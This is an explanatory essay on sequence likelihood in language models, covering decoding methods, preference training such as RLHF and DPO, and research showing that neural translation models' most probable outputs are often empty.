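# Is raising the sequence likelihood of good responses the right target for alignment?

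## Sequence likelihood, sampling and preference training

In everyday engineering use, alignment means getting a language model to respond the way its developers and users want. Most of this work happens in post-training, the stage after a model has been trained to predict large amounts of text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current edition November 2026) divides post-training into three kinds of optimisation: supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference fine-tuning on human judgements of style and helpfulness, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a sum is correct.

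A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Many alignment methods raise the probability of responses people like, and researchers then often use the same probability to measure progress. Machine translation researchers found a reason to doubt this approach: a model's most probable output is often poor and sometimes an empty sentence. Whether this matters for alignment depends on what "likelihood is a good guide" means. People use the phrase for at least three different claims, and telling them apart requires some definitions.

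### The probability of a response

A model reads and writes text as tokens: words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them. At each position the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For a prompt $x$, the probability of a whole response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is the product

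$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where the last token is a special marker that ends the response. This is the chain rule of probability and involves no approximation. The product is the response's *sequence likelihood*. If a model gives "Paris" probability 0.8, then a full stop 0.5, then the end marker 0.9, the response "Paris." has sequence likelihood 0.36.

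Multiplying hundreds of such factors gives very small numbers, so researchers add their logarithms instead. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. "Paris." has a log-likelihood of about −1.02 nats. Adding 0.69 nats doubles the probability, and adding 2.3 multiplies it by ten.

A response's likelihood is the product of its token probabilities, none of which exceeds one, so each further token lowers the likelihood or leaves it unchanged. A response of 100 tokens with probability 0.5 each has a log-likelihood of −69 nats, and one of 200 such tokens has −139, though the longer one may well be the better answer. A shorter response is not always more likely, because one that stops in mid-sentence has a low probability for its end marker. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, point out that people's preferred responses tend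 to be longer, so length alone can push their likelihood below that of worse responses. The usual correction is the *length-normalised likelihood*, the log-likelihood divided by the number of tokens. It makes long and short responses easier to compare, but Chen and colleagues also note that it is unclear how one would sample from a length-normalised distribution, so the score no longer corresponds to anything the model is known to produce.

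### From probabilities to text

The network supplies probabilities for the next token, and a separate procedure picks one. An obvious target is the *mode*, the response with the highest sequence likelihood. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) notes that finding the mode exactly is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method is fast in every case.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so it can miss the mode, which is the most likely complete response. Suppose a response opens with "Well" (probability 0.6) or "Yes" (0.4). After "Yes" it always ends. After "Well" there are two possible continuations, each with probability 0.5. Greedy decoding starts with "Well" and produces a response with likelihood 0.30, while the mode is "Yes", at 0.40. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial responses at each step, extends all of them and retains the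 most probable. With two beams, it finds "Yes". Translation systems have long used beam search, but developers of conversational systems had largely dropped it by 2026, as Aboulalaâ reports in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026).

Chat systems instead use *sampling*, which draws each token at random according to its probability. If nothing reshapes those probabilities, the chance of generating a complete response equals its sequence likelihood. This is why likelihood matters to a model's behaviour. It also means that sampling rarely produces the single most likely response when responses are long. If the top token has probability 0.5 at every step, a sampler picks it ten times in a row in about one of every 1,024 draws.

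In practice, developers reshape the probabilities. *Temperature* $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, approaching greedy decoding as $T$ nears zero, and values above 1 flatten it. Developers can also use a cut-off to remove improbable tokens altogether. Nucleus sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.9.

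Lowering the temperature token by token can make a model's most likely response less likely. At $T = 0.5$, the probability of the opening "Well" rises from 0.60 to 0.69 and its two continuations stay equally likely, while "Yes", the mode, falls from 0.40 to 0.31. Applying the same temperature to whole responses would have raised "Yes" to 0.47. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) distinguish between these local and global methods, and note that local methods do not in general sample the most probable sequences. Exact sampling at the level of whole responses is intractable, so the temperature setting on a commercial model is local.

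What a user cares about is whether the response is any good. Write $q(y)$ for the quality of a response to a given prompt, say 1 for good and 0 for bad. *Expected quality* is the average over what the model produces:

$$\mathbb{E}[q] = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, q(y).$$

The sum runs over every response the model might give, including those no labeller has seen, and $p$ has to be the distribution after any temperature or cut-off is applied. Nobody can compute the whole sum, so evaluators estimate it by sampling responses and having people or other models rate them. A win rate, the share of cases in which a judge prefers the model's response to a fixed competitor's, is one such estimate. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) takes a more general view, starting from the user's own measure of acceptability and treating a model's probability as one possible proxy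 for it.

### Training on examples and on comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way of raising the likelihood of good responses. Developers collect prompts with responses that people wrote or selected, then adjust the model to minimise the average of $-\log p(y \mid x)$ over that collection. This is maximum likelihood estimation. As Aboulalaâ's derivation shows, it is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model,

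$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

a measure of how far distribution $Q$ lies from distribution $P$, with zero meaning that they are identical. A model that reached zero would reproduce the demonstrators' responses at the demonstrators' own frequencies, and its expected quality would equal theirs.

Good demonstrations are expensive, and people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better. To turn such choices into a training signal, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests that also serves to rate sports teams. It posits a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ for each response and sets the probability that a labeller picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ at

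$$\sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

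In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a copy of the language model with its output layer swapped for one that returns a single number, and training maximises the probability of the labellers' actual choices under the formula above. The language model, now written $\pi$, then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

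The left-hand term is the expected quality of responses sampled from the current model (*on-policy* sampling), with the learned reward standing in for $q$. The right-hand term penalizes drift from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the supervised fine-tuned model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and because without it the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

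Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the sampling. Their starting point is that the RLHF objective has a known best solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x, y)\Big),$$

in which each response keeps its reference probability, scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ makes the total come to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over all possible responses, but it is the same for any two responses to one prompt, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference. So it cancels. What remains is easiest to read with a shorthand for the log-ratio of a response,

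$$g(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

which is the number of nats by which that response has gained or lost likelihood since training began. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the dispreferred one, the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO) is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big].$$

The difference $g(y_w) - g(y_l)$ is the *margin*. Multiplying the margin by $\beta$ gives a difference in reward, which $\sigma$ converts into a predicted probability that the labeller would choose $y_w$. The negative logarithm penalises assigning a low probability to the labeller's actual choice. The expectation is over a fixed set of comparisons, so the responses are usually *off-policy*, meaning they were not generated by the model being trained.

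Suppose training raises the log-likelihood of the preferred response from −50 to −48 nats and lowers that of the dispreferred one from −45 to −47. The margin is then 4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the predicted probability is $\sigma(0.4)$, about 0.60, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 (its value for every comparison before training) to 0.51. The model still gives the worse response more likelihood, −47 against −48. Chen and colleagues therefore separate two scores. This case is a success by reward accuracy, which compares the changes since the reference model, but a failure by *ranking accuracy*, which compares the likelihoods themselves. They consider ranking accuracy more relevant in practice because users receive samples from $\pi$, not from the ratio.

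Each gradient step on the loss pushes $\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$ up and $\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$ down, with a weight that grows the more the model's implied rewards favor $y_l$ over $y_w$. Rafailov and colleagues report that training without this weight could cause the model to degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-likelihoods, it can improve while the preferred response becomes less likely, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement.

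### Three claims about likelihood

With these pieces in place, the claims that people run together come apart:

1. Raising the likelihood of good responses is the right training objective.
2. The likelihood of good responses is the right measure of progress.
3. Responses that a model rates as likely are good ones.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest theoretical support for likelihood as an objective. It proves that RLHF and direct maximum likelihood on the comparisons produce the same model, provided that optimisation is exact and that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions. It also reports that, in practice, the two-stage method with on-policy sampling usually does better. The likelihood in that theorem is the probability of the labellers' choices under Bradley–Terry, which depends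 on differences between responses. A method can maximise this probability without maximising the sequence likelihood of good responses.

Likelihood proved an unreliable measure of progress early on. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), for 16 passes over the demonstration data. The validation loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of held-out demonstrations, showed overfitting after one pass. Further passes still improved both the reward model's scores and human labellers' ratings, so stopping when likelihood was highest would have been far too early. The team chose its final supervised model by reward score instead. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch in preference training, where models that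 gave the better responses a higher likelihood did not reliably win more comparisons with their own outputs.

The translation findings concern the third claim, that likely responses are good. So does *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, which found that likelihood works well as a training objective but that searching for the most likely text yields bland or repetitive output. Aboulalaâ's explanation is that high probability means "typical, not correct". In Zenn and Geiping's tests on reasoning, coding and instruction-following benchmarks, likelihood often helped to identify which prompts a model had answered correctly, but it was a poor guide to which of several responses to the same prompt was right.

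None of this refutes the claim that alignment training should raise the likelihood of good responses. A translation model may give its highest probability to an empty sentence and still improve when trained on good translations. Decoding research tests whether high-likelihood outputs are good, whereas alignment training raises the likelihood of outputs that people have judged good, so conclusions about one don't directly apply to the other.

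### When the good response gains and the model gets worse

The claim about measuring progress can fail even when translation is not involved. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the training data contains one of them, A, as an example of a good response.

| Response | Quality | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good, in the data) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
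| B (good, not in the data) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| C (bad) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| **Expected quality** | | **0.60** | **0.40** |

The likelihood of the good response A has doubled, a gain of 0.69 nats in log-likelihood. But a user sampling from the model now gets a bad response 60% of the time, up from 40%, and the model's most likely response has changed from a good one to a bad one. Someone tracking only the likelihood of A would miss these changes and report success.

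Adding C to the data as a dispreferred response does not reveal the problem. A's probability has doubled while C's has risen by only 50%, so the DPO margin for "A over C" is positive, at 0.29, and the loss on that comparison has gone down. The RLHF objective does get worse, if its reward matches true quality, because it averages over everything the model samples, including B. It falls from 0.60 before the change to 0.40 minus a drift penalty after it.

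If A's extra 0.10 had come from B and C in proportion to their probabilities, expected quality would have risen to 0.64. But all responses share the network's parameters, so training that raises A's probability also changes the probability of similar responses, good or bad. *ORPO* (2024), which proposes a preference-training method of that name, fine-tuned a model of 350 million parameters on only the preferred responses in a public dataset of human comparisons. The log-likelihood of the rejected responses rose too, sometimes above that of the preferred ones. This makes C's rise plausible, but the experiment tracked only responses in the dataset. It therefore doesn't show whether a good response outside the data, such as B, would lose probability, and in the table B's loss of 0.30 outweighs A's gain of 0.10.

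## The most probable translation and why it is often empty

Before neural machine translation, the leading systems assembled translations from stored phrases, and searching more widely, with a larger beam, improved the results. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (Yang, Huang and Ma, 2018) gives 100 to 500 as the usual beam size for those systems. Most neural systems used a beam of five or fewer, because wider beams found translations that were more probable but worse.

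*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) measured how beam size affects translation quality for eight language pairs. Quality peaked at a beam of 4 for Czech to English and about 30 for English to Romanian, then fell. Length normalisation moved the peak to a beam of between 30 and 50 in almost all cases and improved the peak quality for five of the eight pairs, but quality still fell at larger beams. It fell mainly because wider beams returned shorter translations.

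Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, tested beam sizes up to 1,000. They scored translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, with a penalty for being too short. Their Russian–English system scored 24.9 with a beam of 10, 22.5 with 150 and 3.7 with 1,000. At 1,000, the output had less than a third as many words as the reference translations, and 37.3% of the translations were empty, meaning the system had produced only the end marker. Adding a bonus for each word, tuned to the beam size, raised the score at 1,000 to 25.7.

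Beam search is approximate even with a beam of 1,000, so results like these left open whether the models gave the highest probability to bad translations or whether beam search was causing the errors. Settling the question required finding the mode, the translation to which a model assigns the highest probability.

### Finding the mode exactly

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, showed that a search can skip nearly all of them and still be certain of finding the best. Each added token lowers a translation's likelihood, so a partial translation is always more likely than any complete translation that begins with it. The search uses this as follows:

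1. Beam search supplies a complete translation. Its log-likelihood is a lower bound on the mode's, since the mode is at least as likely.
2. A depth-first search then extends one partial translation token by token, going back to try the alternatives when it can go no further. At each position it tries the end marker first.
3. If a partial translation falls below the bound, the search drops it together with everything that could follow.
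4. If the search completes a translation that beats the bound, that translation's log-likelihood becomes the new bound.
5. When nothing is left to extend, the best complete translation found so far is the mode.

Step 3 never discards the mode. The search drops the beginning of a translation only when that beginning is less likely than a complete translation it has already found. Any full translation that starts this way is even less likely, so it can't be the mode.

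The earlier example with "Well" and "Yes" shows how the search works. Greedy decoding finds a response with likelihood 0.30, which becomes the initial bound. The search then completes "Yes" and raises the bound to 0.40. It must still expand "Well", whose likelihood of 0.60 is above the bound. Both continuations have likelihood 0.30, so the search drops them, which proves that "Yes" is the mode.

The method can be slow, but less slow than the number of possible translations suggests. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) notes that later work usually found a model's most probable translation after examining fewer than a million partial translations.

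Stahlberg and Byrne ran the search on all 2,169 sentences of the English–German news test from WMT15, the 2015 round of an annual translation competition. Their main model was a Transformer, the network design that today's language models also use.

| Method | BLEU | Output length / reference length | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
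| Beam search, 10 beams | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0.0% | 51.8% |

The model's most probable translation was empty for just over half of the sentences, and almost always for source sentences longer than 40 tokens. Beam search scored well because it failed to find these empty modes. It was otherwise effective. It never returned an empty translation, so the percentages in the table imply that it found about 88% of the modes that contained any words. With the beam widened from 10 to 100, the search took ten times as long and still missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences.

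Other architectures also often gave the empty translation the highest probability. This happened for 47.7% of sentences with an older recurrent network, 41.2% with a convolutional network and 25.8% with a larger Transformer. The larger Transformer also gave the best translations under beam search, at 31.7 BLEU. But the recurrent and convolutional networks had fewer empty modes than the main model and still translated worse (28.6 and 28.8 BLEU), so the share of empty modes is a poor predictor of how well a system translates in practice.

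### How an empty translation wins

Suppose a model gives the end marker a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the very first position. The empty translation consists of that single token, so its likelihood is 0.0001. Now take a good translation of 30 tokens whose probabilities average 0.7 (the geometric average, which is the one that matters for a product). Its likelihood is

$$0.7^{30} \approx 0.00002.$$

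The empty translation has a log-probability of −9.2 nats and the good translation has −10.7, so the empty one is more than four times as likely. Each token of the good translation lowers its log-probability by about 0.36 nats, so it becomes less likely than the empty one at the 26th token.

Most sentences have many acceptable translations, and every choice between two good wordings splits the probability, so an average of 0.7 need not mean that the model is uncertain about the sentence's meaning. Together, the good translations can have nearly all the probability even though each one is less probable than the empty translation, which a sampler would produce about once in 10,000 draws.

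To never be the most probable output, the empty translation would need a probability that shrinks exponentially as source sentences get longer. Yoshida measured this probability on 2,002 sentences in MarianMT, a Chinese–English translation model. It hardly changed, going from about 10 in 100,000 for the shorter sentences to 9 in 100,000 for the longer ones. The most probable translation was empty for 57.7% of the sentences, and more often for long ones, as with Stahlberg and Byrne's models.

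### The best translation of a given length

If short outputs score higher only because their probabilities are products of fewer factors, then comparing translations of the same length should remove most of the problem. Stahlberg and Byrne tested this by restricting the exact search by length. Restricted searches are slower because the bound starts lower and prunes less, so they dropped any sentence that took more than a day and reported results for part of the test set.

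The models favoured short translations in general, and the empty translation is the extreme case. Even when translations had to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the most probable ones were only 30% to 50% of its length.

Fixing the length worked much better. On the 48.3% of sentences for which these searches finished, beam search scored 37.0 BLEU and the most probable translation of any length scored 27.2. The most probable translation of the same length as beam search's output also scored 37.0, and the most probable one of the reference's length scored 37.9. So among translations of a suitable length, the most probable one was at least as good as beam search's output.

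Stahlberg and Byrne also searched for the translation with the best length-normalised likelihood. Their pruning rule doesn't hold for this score, because an extra token can raise an average. They instead found the most probable translation at each length, using a separate bound for each, and compared the winners. The result scored 36.4. They concluded that normalisation leaves the fundamental modelling problem in place, because exact search still did not match beam search. But it fell short by only 0.6 points, compared with 9.8 for the most probable translation without normalisation on the same sentences, so most of the shortfall on these sentences came from length. The comparison leaves out sentences that took too long to search, which may well have behaved worse.

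BLEU gives little idea of what such translations look like. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, printed many of them. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, MarianMT's exact modes gained detail as the required length grew:

| Length in tokens | Log-likelihood (nats) | What the most probable translation reports |
|---|---|---|
| Any | −7.91 | nothing (empty) |
| 4 | −9.22 | four deaths, with no full stop |
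| 6 | −9.77 | four deaths, as a complete sentence |
| 8 | −10.37 | the deaths and the country |
| 10 | −10.63 | the deaths, the country and the bomb |
| 12 | −9.60 | all of that, and that the site was a tourist area |

The 12-token version, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", is the most complete. It is more likely than the versions of 6, 8 and 10 tokens, but the empty translation is about five times as likely. Yoshida also drew ten sentences at random from those with an empty mode and a reference translation of 25 to 35 tokens. The 12-token mode was grammatical for eight of the ten. These translations had to leave things out because searching for longer ones took too much computation, but they did not show the repetition that people had expected to find once empty outputs were excluded.

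### Why the models give empty translations any chance

The arithmetic above assumes that an immediate end marker has a probability of about 1 in 10,000. It doesn't explain why a model trained on full translations would assign the marker such a high probability.

Murray and Chiang blame *label bias*, which arises because the probabilities of the next token must sum to one at every step (local normalisation). If a model gives the beginning of a sentence too much probability, later steps can't reduce it. Their example is a toy model that translates the French "un hélicoptère" word by word and chooses between "a" and "an" before it reaches the noun. Suppose it gives "a" 0.6 and "an" 0.4. "Helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird" can all follow "a", so they share the 0.6 equally and get 0.2 each. Only "autogyro" can follow "an", so "an autogyro" gets the whole 0.4 and is the most probable translation.

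The end marker is an extreme version of "an", since nothing comes after it. For a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing, Murray and Chiang's model gave the empty translation a log-likelihood of −10.1, and the correct translation had fallen below that by its third step. But the end marker ranked only 622nd among the possible first tokens, so a beam of ordinary width discards it at the first step. A wide enough beam keeps it, and the empty translation later ends up with the highest score.

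Local normalisation can't be the whole explanation. The chain rule holds for every distribution over text, including one that matches the data perfectly, so normalising step by step is not an error in itself. Label bias explains why an early overestimate does lasting harm, but not what causes the overestimate.

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, looked for its source. They removed every English–German training pair with an empty side, and with a beam of 512 about half of their models' translations between the two languages were still empty. One cause they identified is label smoothing, a common technique for keeping models from becoming overconfident. With the usual setting, training aims for a probability of 0.9 on the correct token instead of 1, and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the rest of the vocabulary. The loss per token is small,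 but a long translation pays it many times:

| German to English | Reference, per token | Reference of 20 tokens | Empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without smoothing | −0.40 | −8.0 | −8.94 |
| With smoothing | −0.51 | −10.2 | −9.41 |

Smoothing made the empty translation slightly less likely too. It won because the good translation lost more.

Turning smoothing off reduced the share of empty outputs for this language pair from 52.5% to only 43.0%, so smoothing explains a minor part of the problem in these models. Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021) found a larger effect in *Digging Errors in NMT*. In their exact search on English–German, turning smoothing off cut the share of empty modes from 64.7% to 34.9%. Deeper and wider networks in their tests still had empty modes for 45% to 58% of sentences, but adding machine translations of the training sentences cut the share to 0.9%. This may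 be because machine translations tend to vary less than human ones, which would leave more probability for each good translation, but the experiment did not test that cause separately.

The other cause Shi and colleagues found is that sentences of every length end with the same marker. A model learns that the marker is common and that target lengths vary, so it assigns some probability to lengths that never occur in training, including zero. Two experiments support this. In the first, they discarded English–German training pairs with unusual lengths, keeping only the most common half of target lengths for each source length. The share of empty outputs fell from 42.5% to 1.0%, both without label smoothing. In the second, they gave each target length its own end marker. For German to English, the log-likelihood of the empty translation dropped from −9.41 to −30.7, and empty outputs fell from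 52.5% to 2.5%.

This is strong evidence about where the empty translation's probability comes from. But the preference for short translations remained even with separate end markers, as the German–English output was still only 74% as long as the references.

### Bad modes without modelling error

A bad mode can also be a copy of the source sentence rather than a short output. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found that in 1.1% to 2.0% of the training pairs in two standard datasets, the "translation" was mostly a copy of the source. Their English–French model in turn produced copies, and did so more often with wider beams, rising from 2.6% of outputs under greedy decoding to 3.5% with a beam of 20.

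They then added copies to a dataset that had none. Replacing 1% of the translations with copies lowered BLEU by 3.3 at a beam width of 20. At 10%, BLEU fell by more than half at every beam width except greedy decoding. The model gave the first word of a copy a low probability, close to the true rate of copying in the data. But after about three copied words, it gave the next copied word a probability of almost 1, so the rest of the copy barely reduced the total probability. A narrow beam drops the copy at its first word, but a wide beam keeps it long enough for it to become the highest-scoring output. Length normalisation doesn't prevent this, since a copy is about as long as a translation. Cleaning the data does help. On a small, clean portion of the training data, BLEU rose as the beam widened.

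Ott and colleagues noticed that the problem might come from the training data rather than the model. If copies of the source sentence make up 1% of the data and every good translation has a true probability below 1%, the copy is the most probable output, and a perfect model would have to rank it first.

Yoshida and colleagues turned this into a general argument. Suppose a prompt has $N$ equally likely good responses, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples carry one of 10 bad responses instead, chosen at random. Each good response then has probability $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad one $\varepsilon/10$, so a bad response is the mode when

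$$\frac{\varepsilon}{10} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}.$$

For a simple sentence with 20 good translations, the mode is bad only if $\varepsilon$, the fraction of bad examples, is above one third, which would not happen in any usable dataset. But a scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ good abstracts, and then $\varepsilon$ need only exceed about $8 \times 10^{-30}$. If one example in a trillion were bad, a perfectly trained model would have a bad abstract as its mode, even though sampling from it would produce a bad abstract only once in a trillion draws.

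Real datasets contain far more noise than that. Yoshida found that 0.39% of the German–English pairs in Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, had German text but no English. At that rate, the empty translation is the most probable one for any sentence with more than about 256 equally likely good translations. Eight independent choices between two wordings produce that many.

Contamination can't explain every empty mode. Shi and colleagues still found empty modes after removing the empty pairs from their English–German data, although a model that fitted the filtered data perfectly would give an empty translation no probability. Yoshida accepts that these are model errors, but suggests they may be a reasonable generalisation from other noise. Europarl also contains German sentences whose English side breaks off after "And" or "(1)", and someone who had seen those might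 well expect an empty one eventually.

Error and contamination can also combine. In their survey, Welleck and colleagues report the view that even the most likely outputs have such low probabilities that small estimation errors can determine which one ranks first.

### From translation systems to language models

Most of these experiments used translation systems from 2020 or earlier, trained from scratch on sentence pairs. Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search to LLaMA-7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, and to Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. LLaMA-7B's most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco.

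The drop makes sense because the fine-tuning data always contained a full response. Some of the non-empty modes were still poor, however. Alpaca's mode for 46 of the prompts was a placeholder, "<nooutput>", and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. These figures also don't show whether fine-tuning improved the responses that users would get by sampling. The prompts with empty modes followed the pattern from translation. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode asked for a single fact, though its non-empty modes often just repeated the prompt. The fine-tuned models' empty modes came mostly from open-ended prompts, where many different responses would be acceptable.

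Yoshida and colleagues also tried beam search on LLaMA-7B with a classifier that steered it away from poor outputs. Human raters preferred the results to those of ordinary beam search in 55.0% of comparisons, and preferred ordinary beam search in 30.5%. So the model gave fairly high likelihood to some decent responses. But the classifier was trained on a reward model's scores, so it may have improved the responses in ways other than avoiding empty and repetitive ones.

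More recent work has mostly kept to narrow beams. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends widths of two to five. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, compared widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7. With NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, about half of 124 target languages benefited from the widest beam. They also tested Tower+, a 9-billion-parameter language model with extra translation training, and found that widening the beam raised the likelihood of its output most for languages outside that training. Because of the older findings, they tried nothing wider than 7, so their results don't show how often a current model's most probable translation is empty.

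Wide beams have also caused trouble in reasoning tasks. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested beam search on 5,975 reasoning questions with three 7-billion-parameter models. They explain that any score is a noisy guide to quality, so the highest of many scores is likely to be one that noise has inflated, and adding candidates makes this worse. They derive a maximum useful beam width that grows exponentially with $(\Delta/\sigma)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the quality advantage of correct lines of reasoning over incorrect ones and $\sigma$ is the noise in the score. When they scored candidates by perplexity, which ranks text in the same order as length-normalised likelihood, that maximum was 1, so no wider beam improved the answers. When they used the same language models and search but scored candidates with a separate model trained to judge reasoning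 steps, the useful width was at the top of the range they tested.

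## Why the whole distribution can be sound when its mode is not

If a model's most probable translation is empty for half of a test set, it is natural to conclude that something is wrong with the model or its training. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that this conclusion doesn't follow. (MAP, for "maximum a posteriori", is the field's name for decoding that aims at the mode.) Their argument has four steps:

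1. Researchers had found most of the known faults, such as short translations, empty modes and wide beams that make quality worse, by examining the output of beam search or exact search. Both aim at the mode.
2. A translation model spreads its probability over so many sentences that the mode usually holds almost none of it.
3. An output with almost no probability is a poor guide to what the model usually produces. The mode can be far too short even if the model's translations have the right length on average.
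4. Faults in the mode are therefore a reason to stop searching for the mode. On their own, they are not evidence against the model or against maximum likelihood training.

The claim that the mode holds almost no probability is empirical and can be wrong. Eikema and Aziz make an exception for distributions with a sharp peak, which often occur when a question has one short answer. In the earlier example, "Paris." had a likelihood of 0.36, so if that answer were wrong, more than a third of samples would be wrong. Aboulalaâ notes that optimising a reward concentrates probability on preferred responses, so post-training may make such peaks more common.

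The argument removes one reason to think a model is bad, but we still have to examine the model's samples to find out whether it is good.

### The likeliest sequence of coin tosses

Contaminated data can give even a perfect model a bad mode, but a mode can be unrepresentative without any contamination. Aboulalaâ's example is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Heads is the likelier result on every toss, so the most probable sequence is all heads. With 100 tosses, the numbers are as follows:

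| Result of 100 tosses | Number of sequences | Probability of each | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tails | 1 | $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.003% |
| Exactly 10 tails | $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ | $7.6 \times 10^{-15}$ | 13% |
| 5 to 15 tails | $3.1 \times 10^{17}$ | varies | 94% |

If a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is flipped 100 times, the all-heads sequence is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with ten tails. But there are 17 trillion sequences with ten tails, so one of them comes up in 13% of trials, while all heads comes up about once in 38,000 trials.

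Information theorists call the sequences that do come up the *typical set*. Their log-probability per toss is close to the coin's average of −0.325 nats, which is the negative of its entropy. All heads has −0.105 nats per toss, so it is too probable to belong to the typical set. As the number of tosses grows, the total probability of the typical set approaches one and the probability of all heads shrinks exponentially.

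Someone who judged this coin by its mode would conclude that it never lands tails. Unlike a coin toss, each token in a text depends on the tokens before it, so we need to measure whether translation models are like this coin.

### What 1,000 samples contain

Eikema and Aziz trained Transformers to translate between English and German, using 5.9 million sentence pairs, and between English and both Nepali and Sinhala, for which very little data exists. They did not use label smoothing. For each source sentence, they drew 1,000 samples from the model's distribution without changing the temperature or applying a cut-off. The source sentences came from held-out portions of the training data and from separate test sets, which were less like the training data, especially for Nepali and Sinhala. The ranges below cover the different language pairs and directions.

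| | Held-out sentences, all languages | Test sentences, German | Test sentences, Nepali and Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of all probability that the samples covered | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Sentences for which all 1,000 samples differed | 3.3–37.0% | 41.5–46.7% | 52.1–87.3% |
| Sentences for which the samples included the beam search output | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |

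The middle row is the most direct evidence about the mode. A translation with a probability of 1% would appear about ten times in 1,000 samples, so if all 1,000 differ, even the mode almost certainly has a probability below 1%. All 1,000 differed for over 40% of the German test sentences and most of the Nepali and Sinhala ones. This was less common on held-out sentences, so the claim that the mode holds almost no probability is weaker for text that closely resembles the training data.

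Empty translations were rare. At least one appeared among the 1,000 samples for 7.2% to 29.1% of held-out sentences and 2.8% to 33.3% of test sentences, depending on the language pair. Those sentences had 1.2 empty translations on average. Across all sentences, that is roughly one in every 2,500 to 30,000 samples. The empty translation may well have been the mode as often for these models as for those in Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search, but a user who received samples would almost never have seen it.

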